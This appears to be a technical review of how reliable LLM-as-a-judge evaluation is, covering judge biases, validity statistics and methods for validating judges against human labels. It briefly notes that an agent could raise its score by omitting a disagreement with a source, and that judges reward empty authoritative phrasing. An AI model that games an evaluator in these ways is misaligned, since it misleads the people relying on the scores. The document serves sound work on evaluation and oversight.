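Developers have since released newer models than those in either benchmark. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten judges, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each judge received a difficult exam question, the correct answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model was right. Across 600 questions, the judges were 96.5% accurate on average, and no combination of judge and prompt fell below 92.7%.

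The judge only has to compare two answers, which is easier than checking a source. The accuracy figure is also partly circular, because for 553 of the 600 questions, the "true" label was the verdict that at least 90% of the judge set-ups had given. On the other 47, which people labeled, changing only the model changed the verdict 36.5% of the time.

The newer judges still differed in the direction of their errors. On the 124 questions where nearly all the set-ups agreed, GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were all false fails and Gemini 3.7 Flash's were all false passes. Another Gemini model had written the answers, so self-preference may explain some of Gemini 3.7 Flash's leniency.

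More detailed prompts made the judges stricter but not noticeably more accurate. False passes made up 81.3% of errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with the longest one. Rewriting a rubric can therefore replace false passes with false failures while accuracy stays the same.

### One step or the whole record

Smaller units helped every judge that *Time to REFLECT* tested both ways. In the step-by-step version, the judge sees the question, the earlier steps and one next step to score. With a rubric, the results were:

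| Judge | Reasoning faults, whole record | Reasoning faults, single step | Report faults, whole report | Report faults, single passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 34.0% |

A fault that barely changes the score of a long record changes the score of a single step much more. But judges noticed some faults more easily when they could see the whole text, such as a report drifting off topic or an agent failing to reflect on what it still didn't know.

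REFLECT can't show how many sound steps a judge would wrongly flag, because it only compares two versions of the same text. Mohammadi (2026) measured this in *trajectory-judge*, using a simulated customer support desk. A judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of four types of fault. Those faults had left the reply unchanged, so the judge was reading the same text as in the clean runs and could not have detected them. It flagged them only because it flagged a lot of runs.

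The same 14-billion-parameter model, told to check each step, flagged every fault of those four types and none of 100 clean runs. These runs came from a scripted support desk, where every step has a known correct action. Open-ended research lacks that, so the judge would probably be less accurate on a research agent. In the AgentEval tests, judging steps separately also raised more false alarms.

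### Separate criteria or one overall score

A judge can give one overall score or score several qualities separately, which software then averages. When judging single passages of reports in REFLECT, separate scores raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 34.8% to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 23.2% to 56.9%. For single reasoning steps, separate scores barely changed GPT-5.4's accuracy and reduced Qwen3-32B's from 34.3% to 21.4%. *Time to REFLECT* attributes this to the extra work of tracking several qualities through a long record, which weaker judges can't do reliably.

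Some of the improvement on reports may come from the scoring rule. An average of four scores from 1 to 5 can take 17 values, while a single score from 1 to 10 can take ten. The average is therefore less likely to produce a tie, and every tie counts as a miss in REFLECT. A fairer test would use an overall score with as many possible values as the average.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a better argument for separate criteria. In the study, 21 judges compared pairs of answers overall and on 87 individual qualities. When two judges preferred different answers overall, they still agreed on 85.9% of the individual comparisons. In one case, judges split 11 to 8 over two home workout plans, although all 19 agreed on which was more specific. The analysis counted only judgments that stayed the same when the answers swapped places, which probably raises the agreement somewhat.

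Judges therefore often agree on individual qualities but weight them differently. A developer can keep the individual judgments and set the weights in software. When Cao and colleagues fitted the weights to reference labels, average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. This doesn't help much with facts, because changing the weights can't determine which judge is right when they disagree about accuracy. Among judges that preferred different answers, agreement on factual accuracy was only 64.2%.

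An automated judge may do about as well as a person when the criteria are narrow yes-or-no questions. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specifications, a single judge agreed with a human reviewer on 89.9% of criteria, while two reviewers agreed with each other on 89.6%. The comparison covers only two reviewers and 28 responses.

### Scoring one item or comparing two

Automated judges are often more accurate when they compare two texts than when they score each one separately. In *PersEvalBench*, accuracy rose from 63.0% with separate scores to 89.0% when the judge was given both responses together.

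Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, explains why separate scores can be unreliable even with a very large test. Judges disagree about which systems deserve higher scores, and adding test questions doesn't average out that disagreement. With one judge and unlimited questions, the highest possible reliability is

ceiling = σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₛⱼ²)

where σₛ² is the variation between systems and σₛⱼ² is the variation that arises because different judges favor different systems. For six current judges scoring answers from 0 to 5 on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, the ceiling was 0.798. When judges compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, it was 0.986. The second figure rests on only 11 systems and four judges, and it concerns ranking systems, not finding errors.

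Comparing replies isn't always better than scoring them separately. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between the two methods. Many of the models it tested gave every reply the same score, but some of those that used the full scale did better with separate scores than with comparisons.

A citation probe usually has only one version of a claim, so the judge has nothing to compare it with until the agent revises it. If the cited source is a 12-week trial and the agent changes "an effective long-term treatment" to "an effective treatment", a judge can rate the new claim as closer to the source. But the new claim is still too broad, so the judge also needs to grade it pass or fail on its own.

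### Cheap or expensive judges

The two benchmarks seem to give conflicting evidence on whether an expensive judge is worth the money. Leung and colleagues found that price didn't predict accuracy. GPT-5 mini cost about one twenty-third as much as Claude Opus 4.6, did better on relevance, and came close on support. In REFLECT, more expensive set-ups generally did better, and judges that compared both versions and reasoned before answering did best.

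The length of the text probably explains most of this. Checking one claim against one page is a narrow task that small models can do fairly well, while following an agent through dozens of steps is much harder. Even in REFLECT, price didn't determine which model did best, since the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B scored highest on reasoning.

It therefore makes sense to start with a cheap judge for citations and spend more on judging long records. Reducing the judge's reasoning effort may also save money. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that low effort was as accurate as medium effort, although their judges were given the correct answer. A cheap judge with a 47% false fail rate can still be expensive if each false alarm makes the agent rewrite a good sentence.

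### Which way the scale runs

A judge that understands its rubric should reach the same conclusion whether "excellent" is 5 or 1. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this with seven judges on five benchmarks by reversing the numbers and leaving the descriptions alone. They then converted the reversed scores back:

converted score = lowest score + highest score − reversed score

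On a five-point scale, a reversed score of 1 becomes 5. Judges also vary between identical runs, so the study subtracts that variation:

effect of reversal = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal and a reversed run

On a set of news summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when rerun with the same scale, but only 80.8% of the time when the scale was reversed, a drop of 16.9 points. The drop was about 4 points for GPT-5.4 and exceeded 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark.

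Reversal had relatively little effect on judgments that compare a text with a source. For six of the seven judges, it had the least effect on judgments of whether a summary was consistent with its source, which is close to what a faithfulness probe measures. For the seventh, GPT-5.4, it had the largest effect (8.7 points) on those judgments.

Averaging a normal and a reversed score brought judges closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, but usually only slightly, and it doubles the number of calls. Kim and colleagues didn't test yes-or-no verdicts. For most probes, keeping the same scale across runs is probably enough, because a constant bias distorts a comparison between two versions of an agent less than changing the scale halfway through.

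The numbers used in a rating scale also affect judges' accuracy. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges rate how toxic sentences were on a scale from −3 to 3, the ratings were 0.31 points too high after conversion to a seven-point scale, probably because the judges treated 0 as "not toxic" instead of as the middle of the scale. Longer prompts that described each score reduced the problem.

### Position, length and self-preference

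In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that language model judges tend to prefer answers in a certain position, longer answers, and their own answers. Newer judges still show all three biases, though to very different degrees.

**Position bias** matters when a judge compares two texts. In Anand's tests, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) swapped the order of paired summaries and found that judges that had to pick a winner chose the same position both times in 24% (GPT-OSS-120B) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs. Across the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the first answer's win rate differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 19.2 points (Qwen3 8B). The usual remedy is to run both orders and treat conflicting results as a tie.

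**Length.** Longer answers are sometimes better, so a judge that prefers them isn't necessarily biased. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality by padding answers with filler. Three of its judges preferred the padded version, while Claude slightly preferred the original. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), which covers 15 judges, found that obvious filler lowered an answer's chances, and that the additions that helped were authoritative-sounding sentences with no content. A developer can test a citation judge for this by adding an empty phrase such as "as extensive research has established" to claims that should fail.

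**Self-preference** is the most serious of the three biases for probes, because it also affects judges that grade one item at a time, and developers may use the same model to write and to judge. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program could check, so the right verdict was certain. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it themselves. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the bias changed models' scores by up to 10 points.

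Hiding which model wrote an answer doesn't stop judges from favoring their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, telling judges which model had written each answer changed the bias by only about 8%. Judges also favored answers from other models in their family about as much as they favored their own. A probe's judge should therefore come from a different model family than the writer. Using several judges reduces the bias further, but Pombal and colleagues found that some remains.

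## What it takes for a judge's score to be valid

A faithfulness judge that passes every fluent sentence would be perfectly reliable but useless, because its verdicts would be the same whatever the sources contained. Research agents almost always write fluently, so the judge would pass the wrong-number claim, the silent claim and the long-term claim every time.

What a pass is worth depends on how much more often good claims pass than bad ones:

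weight of a pass = share of good claims that pass / share of bad claims that pass

In the earlier example of 100 claims, 80 of them good, the judge passed 95% of the good claims and 40% of the bad ones, which gives a weight of about 2.4. The odds that a randomly picked claim is good are 4 to 1, and a pass raises them to 9.5 to 1 (76 good claims to 8 bad). The fluency judge passes everything, so the weight is 1 and a pass leaves the odds at 4 to 1.

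### The argument for an outside check

The case for testing judges against something other than judges has three premises:

1. A score is evidence of a property only if it tends to change when the property changes and to stay put when it doesn't.
2. Repeated runs can't show this, because neither the claim nor the source changes between runs.
3. Agreement among judges can't show it, because judges can agree by making the same mistakes.

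If all three are true, something other than the judges has to establish whether the property is present.

The premise about agreement is the easiest to challenge, since agreement is good evidence when judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose two judges each pass 95% of good claims and 40% of bad ones. If their mistakes are independent, both will pass about 90% of the good claims but only 16% of the bad ones, so a good claim is 5.6 times as likely as a bad one to pass both. If the second judge repeats every mistake of the first, that ratio is only 2.4, the same as for a single pass. The agreement rate makes the worse pair look better, because the independent judges agree on 83% of the 100 claims, while the judges with identical mistakes agree on all of them. Measuring how far the mistakes overlap requires knowing the right answers.

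In practice, different judges often make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary judges with classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer. Where one of these classifiers was most confidently wrong, 96% of the ordinary judges' verdicts repeated its error, compared with the 50% expected if their mistakes were independent. On all seven sets of texts with graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Some of those errors may reflect different grading conventions, since the human raters worked from different instructions and most of the judges graded more harshly than people did.

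Differences of convention are less likely to explain a result in *Beyond Consensus* (2025), where 14 models checked whether other models' outputs were valid. Of the invalid outputs, 26% got past all 14 models and only 2% were caught by all of them. If the models made mistakes independently, no combination of miss rates could produce both figures.

Some developers still treat agreement among judges as evidence that the judges are valid. *Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026) chose its judges partly for how well their scores correlated with the average across all candidate judges, then cited their consistency with each other (0.96, where 1 is perfect) as grounds for relying on them. Selecting judges by that correlation would penalize one that caught errors the others missed.

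The outside evidence doesn't have to come from people, because a deliberately planted error, such as 16 mmHg in place of 6 mmHg, is wrong regardless of what any rater thinks.

### Statistics that need no labels

Exam boards have long measured the reliability of tests without knowing the right mark for every answer, and evaluators have begun to apply the same statistics to judges. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows why these can't reveal whether a judge is accurate. One is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank a set of answers:

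KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / σ²)

K is the number of items, pⱼ is the share of answers that pass item j, and σ² is the variance of the total scores. The formula does not depend on whether the verdicts are right.

Zhu constructed short science answers so that the correct verdict on each of ten checklist items was certain, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable verdicts on 180 of the answers. The judge had a false pass rate of 10.4% and a false fail rate of 0.1%. KR-20 was 0.522 on its verdicts and 0.523 on the correct ones. A perfect judge would therefore have scored about the same, so a KR-20 of 0.52 is not evidence that a judge is mediocre. In simulations with the judge's overall error rate held fixed, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

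The Livingston–Lewis method, which estimates how often pass-or-fail decisions are correct, did even worse. With a pass mark of five items, it estimated the real judge's accuracy at 0.81 and a perfect judge's at 0.78, while the real judge's actual accuracy was 0.93. The method treats the ten items as a sample from a longer checklist and counts chance differences in which items were selected as error. That makes sense for an exam board that will set different questions next year, but not for a developer who wants to know whether the judge applied this checklist correctly.

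Zhu tested only one judge, but the main point follows from the formulas. Zhu proposes also computing each statistic on the correct verdicts, which shows how much of its value comes from the answers. This requires labels, which these statistics seemed to make unnecessary.

### Changing the claim and watching the verdict

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested directly whether verdicts change when they should. If J(x) is the judge's verdict on claim x, and x′ is an edited version of x, they measure

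S = probability that J(x′) = J(x) when the edit leaves the property alone

R = probability that J(x′) ≠ J(x) when the edit changes the property

S is the judge's stability and R is its responsiveness. A judge that always returns the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Neither number limits the other, so we can't infer whether a judge notices a real change from evidence that it ignores formatting and length.

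The property in the study was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, which is close to what NIST's completeness and sufficiency probes check. A model made small edits to claims. Scope edits widened what a claim covers, as dropping "mild" from "mild hypertension" would. Strength edits made a claim more certain, as dropping "may" would. Surface edits changed only the formatting, tone or word order. After a model from a different family checked the edits, three people compared each edited sentence with its original, without knowing which was which, and decided whether one claimed more than the other. An edit stayed in the test only if most of them saw the intended effect, which left 246 scope and strength edits and 96 surface edits.

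Seven judges from other model families graded the claims, across four domains. Chen and colleagues converted the grades to verdicts with a cut-off at which each judge stayed stable on at least 90% of surface edits:

| Judge | Agreement with its own earlier grades | Stability (S) | Responsiveness (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.41 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.83 | 0.906 | 0.447 |
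| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.00 | 0.968 | 0.408 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.96 | 0.958 | 0.309 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.68 | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.98 | 0.979 | 0.168 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.97 | 0.979 | 0.093 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.945 | 0.319 |

On average, the judges missed about two-thirds of the real changes. The most responsive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also the least consistent when it graded the same claim again, partly because it used more of the scale. A developer who picked a judge for its repeatability could easily have chosen Llama 4 Scout, which detected fewer than one change in ten.

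These judges' verdicts changed after 31.9% of real changes and 5.5% of surface edits. A changed verdict is therefore fairly good evidence of a real change, but an unchanged one is weak evidence that nothing real has changed. A looser cut-off would catch more real changes but also flag more surface edits. The judges were mostly small or cheap models, so the average probably understates what the best models of late 2026 can do.

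All seven judges detected scope edits more often than strength edits (38.3% against 26.2% on average), although the difference was negligible for Llama 4 Scout. They did worst on edits that removed a hedge, detecting only 21% of them. A judge must detect such edits to apply NIST's rule that "suggests" must not become "proves". Chen and colleagues also offer an explanation for Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that asking for accuracy makes summaries overgeneralize more, but they haven't yet tested it.

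The same study examined the public datasets that developers use to validate judges, most of which record which of two answers is better. Chen and colleagues built simple predictors that use only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. On the four datasets with paired answers, the predictors were right 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did best on human votes from MT-Bench. Another dataset, RewardBench, was designed to remove the advantage of long answers. As a result, picking the shorter answer is right 60% of the time.

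High agreement with such labels can be some evidence of validity, although Chen and colleagues conclude otherwise. A judge that matches 67% of the MT-Bench votes may be relying only on style, but one that matches 85% must be using something these predictors don't capture. It is sensible, as they recommend, to report the predictor's score next to the judge's. The same practice applies to planted errors, because if the model that plants them also makes the sentences longer, a judge can catch every error by measuring length. In a dataset built by some of the same researchers, where the label depends on how a model generated the text, surface features identified the preferred version 99.6% of the time.

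### A judge that answered the wrong question

A judge can respond to every change in a text and still measure the wrong thing if its rubric sets the wrong criterion. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdraws the claim, made in a June 2026 preprint, that errors spread when AI agents read each other's work.

In the experiments, a planner, a booking agent and an advisor plan a trip together, and the booking agent's instructions name the wrong city. The judge, GPT-4o mini, received six facts about the trip and flagged each one that an agent's output contradicted, with instructions to count any incompatible statement. In a later version of the experiment, the share of facts it flagged rose from 28.9% to 55.4% when the agents could read each other's full output, which made it look as if the wrong city was spreading.

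But an agent that writes that the booking lists Lisbon although the task says Barcelona has caught the error. The judge's instructions required it to flag that sentence anyway. In October, Rodrigues had three judges from three companies label 1,832 saved outputs again, this time separating the wrong values that an agent asserted from those it only attributed to someone else:

| Share of facts with | Agents work alone | Agents read each other's output | Change in points |
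|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag from the original judge | 28.9% | 55.4% | +26.5 |
| A wrong value of either kind, new judges | 27.3% | 47.3% | +20.0 |
| A wrong value attributed to someone else | 14.8% | 36.9% | +22.0 |
| A wrong value asserted | 12.5% | 10.4% | −2.1 |

The planner and the advisor wrote 50 of the outputs in the shared condition. The new judges found that 49 of these outputs attributed the wrong city to another source and that none of the 50 asserted it.

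A better judge would not have helped. The three new judges reproduced most of the original increase when Rodrigues counted their labels the way the original judge had, and even a flawless judge following the original instructions would have had to flag every report of the conflict. The planner and the advisor write five of every eight outputs, and two of the six facts (the city and its airport) depend on the wrong destination. If all their outputs mentioned both wrong values, the flagged share would rise by 5/8 × 2/6, or 20.8 percentage points, the most they could add on those two facts. They actually added 20.4 points, and none of that came from adopting an error.

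Whether sharing spreads errors is less certain, because the shared condition had only ten trials and no person has yet checked the new labels. In 40 further trials per condition, asserted errors fell by 5.1 points when both Claude judges had to flag an error for it to count, and rose by 1.6 points when either judge was enough. The flaw in the original question doesn't depend on these results, since anyone can see it by reading the instructions next to the outputs.

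A research report faces the same risk whenever it discusses a claim it rejects. "A press release called the drug a long-term treatment, but the trial lasted 12 weeks" is a good sentence, and a judge told to flag anything that conflicts with the evidence could fail it. An agent could then improve its score by leaving out the disagreement.

Poorly defined questions also cause some of the disagreement between judges and people. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a judge and a person checked 521 fields of bibliographic records, and their kappa was 0.67. The judge graded a preprint's identifier more harshly than the person did when the reference was to the published version of the same paper. Without that field and one other where the definitions clashed, kappa was 0.84. Choosing which fields to drop after seeing the results inflates the agreement, but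 the remedy is clearly to define what counts as a match rather than to use a larger model. Leung and colleagues traced many of their judges' disagreements about relevance to a similar fault in their relevance prompt, which also asks whether the page supports the claim.

### Labels that judges helped to write

Outside evidence is useful only if it is independent. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reports that circularity is worst when the same model writes and scores the text. Self-preference is part of the reason, but shared errors would be a problem even without it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because they accept wrong answers that they would also have given. A citation judge is given the source, so it can rely less on prior knowledge,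 but it may still misread a passage in the same way as the writer.

The labels can also be circular. Two of the judges that Leung and colleagues tested, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were also part of the council of six models that proposed the labels. GPT-5 mini ranked first on relevance, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on support. The council was unanimous on 870 of the 1,248 decisions, and the human reviewer confirmed those labels, so on 70% of the test these two judges were scored against labels they had already proposed.

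Leung and colleagues reply that the 378 disputed decisions, which the reviewer settled, provide a comparison independent of the council. The reviewer didn't follow any one model, since council members matched the final label between 38% and 85% of the time. In those cases GPT-5 mini kept its lead on relevance but Claude Opus 4.6 lost its lead on support, so the defense works only for GPT-5 mini's result. The disputed decisions also can't show how many errors all six models shared and the reviewer let through.

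People who see a model's answer tend to move towards it. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators agreed with a model's labels 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labeled themes in community conversations. Those who saw suggestions adopted many of them and felt more confident, but worked no faster. Grading the model against their labels raised its measured performance.

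Both experiments used older models and tasks with several defensible answers, where a suggestion can most easily sway someone. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for citations. Trained assessors agreed with GPT-4o's verdict on 56% of cited sentences when they worked from scratch and on 72% when they could see the verdict, though the two groups of sentences covered different topics. Some of the increase may come from more accurate labels, because a suggestion can point an assessor to a line they had overlooked. Even so, labels made this way don't show how the judge compares with a person working alone.

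A milder kind of circularity arises when people label the items blind and then review only their disagreements with the judge. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) uses this method and reports a kappa of 0.91 for a judge of code hallucinations. Suppose a judge is right on 85% of pass-or-fail items and a person on 90%, with independent mistakes. They agree on 78%. If the person corrects all their own wrong labels among the disagreements, agreement rises to 86.5%, slightly above the judge's true accuracy of 85%. The extra 1.5 points are items that both got wrong, which nobody reviews. The bias is small if the mistakes are independent and the reviewer doesn't favour the judge.

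### When judges agree with people as well as people do

Several studies have found judges that agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. The most careful is *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark that asks models to find formulas that explain scientific data. Five experts labeled 135 items for each of three grading tasks without seeing the judge's answers. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested whether a judge could tell if a chatbot's response broke a given rule. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) and *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) examined what models do when users dispute their claims.

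| Study | What the judge decides | Kappa, judge and people | Kappa, people with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Does a formula meet the scientific requirements? | 0.82 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Huang and colleagues | How much of a hidden formula did the model recover? | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.90 |
| Huang and colleagues | Does a formula written from memory match the published one? | 0.77 | 0.62 to 0.88 |
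| *EUDAIMONIA* | Does a response break a given rule? | 0.71 | Within 0.05 of that |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | What happens to the disputed claim? | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| *Beyond Social Pressure* | Does the model give in? | 0.41 to 0.47 | 0.40 |

Huang and colleagues' comparison slightly favors the judge, because it measures the judge against the majority of five experts but measures the experts against each other in pairs. If each expert is independently right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no item, two of them agree on 82% of items. A judge as good as one expert would agree with the majority on 89%. The judge's 0.82 on scientific requirements, at the bottom of the experts' range, suggests that it was somewhat worse than a typical expert. It was still a good judge. It could run code to test each formula, and it worked from a written list of requirements.

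Parity between a judge and human annotators means less when the annotators hardly agree with each other. A kappa of 0.40 between two annotators suggests that the category is vague, and a judge that matches it shows only that the category is vague for the judge too. Matching averages are even weaker evidence that a judge is valid. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which tested a chatbot that answers questions about university policy, people gave its answers an average of 1.63 out of 2 for being grounded in the source and the judge gave 1.67, but the kappa between them on individual answers was only 0.40.

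Judges have done poorly on other tasks. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that the best automated entries matched human assessors on document relevance only 30% to 34% of the time.

Low agreement can also come from errors in the human labels. Thakur and colleagues had another person review 537 cited sentences on which the assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed. Among the sentences first labeled from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31%. Some assessors had overlooked a supporting statement in the middle of a passage. Others had apparently relied on their own knowledge and marked as fully supported a sentence whose content the passage didn't mention. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as treating police and security specialists as the same thing. One extra reader can't settle who was right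 overall, but the result is a good reason not to treat a single person's labels as the truth.

Each of these studies is itself an outside check, so their results are consistent with the argument for outside checks. They do refute the idea that automated judges are invalid in general. When the criteria are explicit and the judge has the evidence, a good judge can replace an additional human rater. That conclusion has to be established again for each task, since in *Reliability without Validity* some judges moved by as many as 14 places in a ranking of 21 from one benchmark to another.

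How much human labels matter also depends on the property being judged. The number in a claim is either right or wrong, but whether the silent claim should have mentioned the dropouts is a matter of judgment. The best available standard for that is the opinion of several informed people who have seen the reader's question, and if they split evenly, nobody can show that a judge is right.

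## Testing a judge against human labels and correcting its scores

A developer tests a judge by having people label a set of cited claims without the judge's help, then counting how often its verdicts differ from theirs. The developer can also use these counts to correct the judge's reported pass rates. Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union tell evaluators to validate judges this way, on a representative sample, in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026).

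Their guide builds on AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests that NIST released in January 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement of the draft, describes voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results, but doesn't mention judges. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science refers evaluators to the draft for more detail on scoring. It advises them to consider several judges or rubrics and measure how well they agree, but doesn't say how many labels a test needs or what error rate is acceptable.

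### Choosing the claims

Before labeling starts, the developer has to write down what counts as a pass. For faithfulness, that includes how much inference to allow, as in the silent claim's step from "fell" to "lowered". For completeness, the labelers also need the reader's question. If the judge gives scores from 0 to 1, the developer should also set the passing cut-off before labeling.

A pilot shows whether people can apply the definition. Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) trained annotators on worked examples for *Judge's Verdict*, a benchmark of judges, then gave them 350 trial tasks and required 80% accuracy before they could label the real items. Three people then graded each of 1,994 answers, and the average kappa between pairs of graders was 0.80. The graders could compare each answer with a correct one, which is easier than deciding whether a study supports a claim.

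The claims should come from the agent's own audit trail, along with the exact passages the judge received. A random sample may contain too few bad claims to measure the false pass rate precisely. If 10% of an agent's claims are bad, a random sample of 200 will include about 20 bad ones. A false pass rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 20 points when measured on 20 bad claims, and about 9 points when measured on 100.

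A quicker way to find bad claims is to look among those the judge failed, but the developer then has to weight the results. Suppose the judge has passed 850 of 1,000 claims and failed 150. People label all the failed claims and a random 150 of the passed ones:

| Judge's verdict | Claims | Labeled | Labeled bad | Estimated bad in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 850 | 150 | 15 | 85 |
| Fail | 150 | 150 | 105 | 105 |

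Among the labeled claims, the judge passed 15 of the 120 bad ones, or 12.5%. But each labeled pass represents almost six passed claims, so the judge's false pass rate across all claims is about 85 out of 190, or 45%. A developer who labeled only the claims the judge failed would find no false passes.

### Labeling them and counting the errors

Two people label each claim separately. They see the question, the claim and the passage, but not the judge's verdict and rationale or the agent's name, any of which could sway them. If they disagree, a third person decides, or the two settle it by a procedure the developer chose beforehand. The original labels are worth keeping because they show how often people disagree. When many disagreements come from the same ambiguity in the definition, the definition needs rewriting and those claims need relabeling.

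Suppose this produces 100 good and 100 bad claims, and the judge passes 92 of the good ones and 30 of the bad ones. Its false fail rate is 8% and its false pass rate is 30%. Statisticians usually express the same two facts the other way round:

sensitivity = share of good claims that pass = 1 − false fail rate = 0.92

specificity = share of bad claims that fail = 1 − false pass rate = 0.70

How good this judge needs to be depends on what it is for, and the developer should write down the requirement before seeing the results. The judge may well be good enough to track an agent's overall failure rate, since a correction can allow for its errors, but it lets through three of every ten bad claims, so it can't replace a person who checks every citation.

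### Keeping some labels unseen

When a judge tests poorly, developers usually rewrite the rubric and test again. If they reuse the same labels each time, the score rises partly through luck. Suppose a judge is right 85% of the time with each of 20 rubric versions, and its mistakes are independent across versions. On 100 claims, the best version will typically score about 91%, but it will drop back to 85% on new claims.

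The remedy is to tune the rubric on some of the labels and keep the rest for one final test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests that evaluators adjusting the prompts of the model under test try ideas on two to five items, tune on 70–80% of the items and save 20–30% for the final result. It adds that the absolute numbers of items matter more than the percentages.

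For a judge, I would expect those percentages to leave too little for the final test.

If a developer holds back a quarter of 200 labels for the final test, the false pass rate would be measured on about 25 bad claims, and a rate of 30% would have a margin of error of 18 points. Holding back half is safer. All the claims from one report or source should go into the same part, or the final test will contain near-copies of claims used to develop the rubric. Once the developer changes the rubric in response to the final test, those labels are no longer unseen.

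### Planted errors

A program can plant 100 errors in good claims within minutes, while finding 100 bad claims takes many hours of reading. The right verdict on each altered claim follows from the edit. Planted errors are also the only practical way to test a judge on faults that the agent rarely makes. They need a matching set of harmless edits, like the surface edits in Chen and colleagues' test.

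A weakness of planted errors is that the developer chooses the mix of error types, which may not match the agent's real errors. Suppose a judge catches 95% of wrong numbers but only 40% of dropped qualifications. On a planted set with 80 wrong numbers and 20 dropped qualifications, its specificity is 0.84. If the agent's real errors are 20% wrong numbers and 80% dropped qualifications, its specificity on them is 0.51. Planted errors also can't include kinds of error that nobody has thought of.

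Tuning on artificial data carries a similar risk. RAND, a US research organization, compared automated graders and found that automatic methods of improving the grader's prompt often overfitted to synthetic validation data. Planted errors therefore work best as a supplement to error rates measured on real claims, for example as a quick check after every software update.

### Reading agreement when people disagree

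Huang and colleagues' comparison slightly favored the judge because it measured the judge, but not the experts, against a pooled opinion. Individual errors partly cancel out in a median or majority, so a pooled opinion is easier to match than one person's. The usual comparison between judges and people has the same bias.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, measured how much this matters. In one of their three datasets, six people had scored how well each of 400 commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to changes in code) explained the reason for the change. GPT-4 had scored the same messages. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

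| Comparison | All 400 messages | The 200 most disputed |
|---|---|---|
| People with each other | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 with the median of all six people | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| One person with the median of the other five | 0.78 | 0.57 |

When GPT-4 and each person are both scored against a median of human opinion, GPT-4 leads by 0.06 on the disputed messages, which could easily be chance. Over all the messages, people do slightly better. GPT-4's lead on the disputed messages seems far larger when only GPT-4 is scored against a median.

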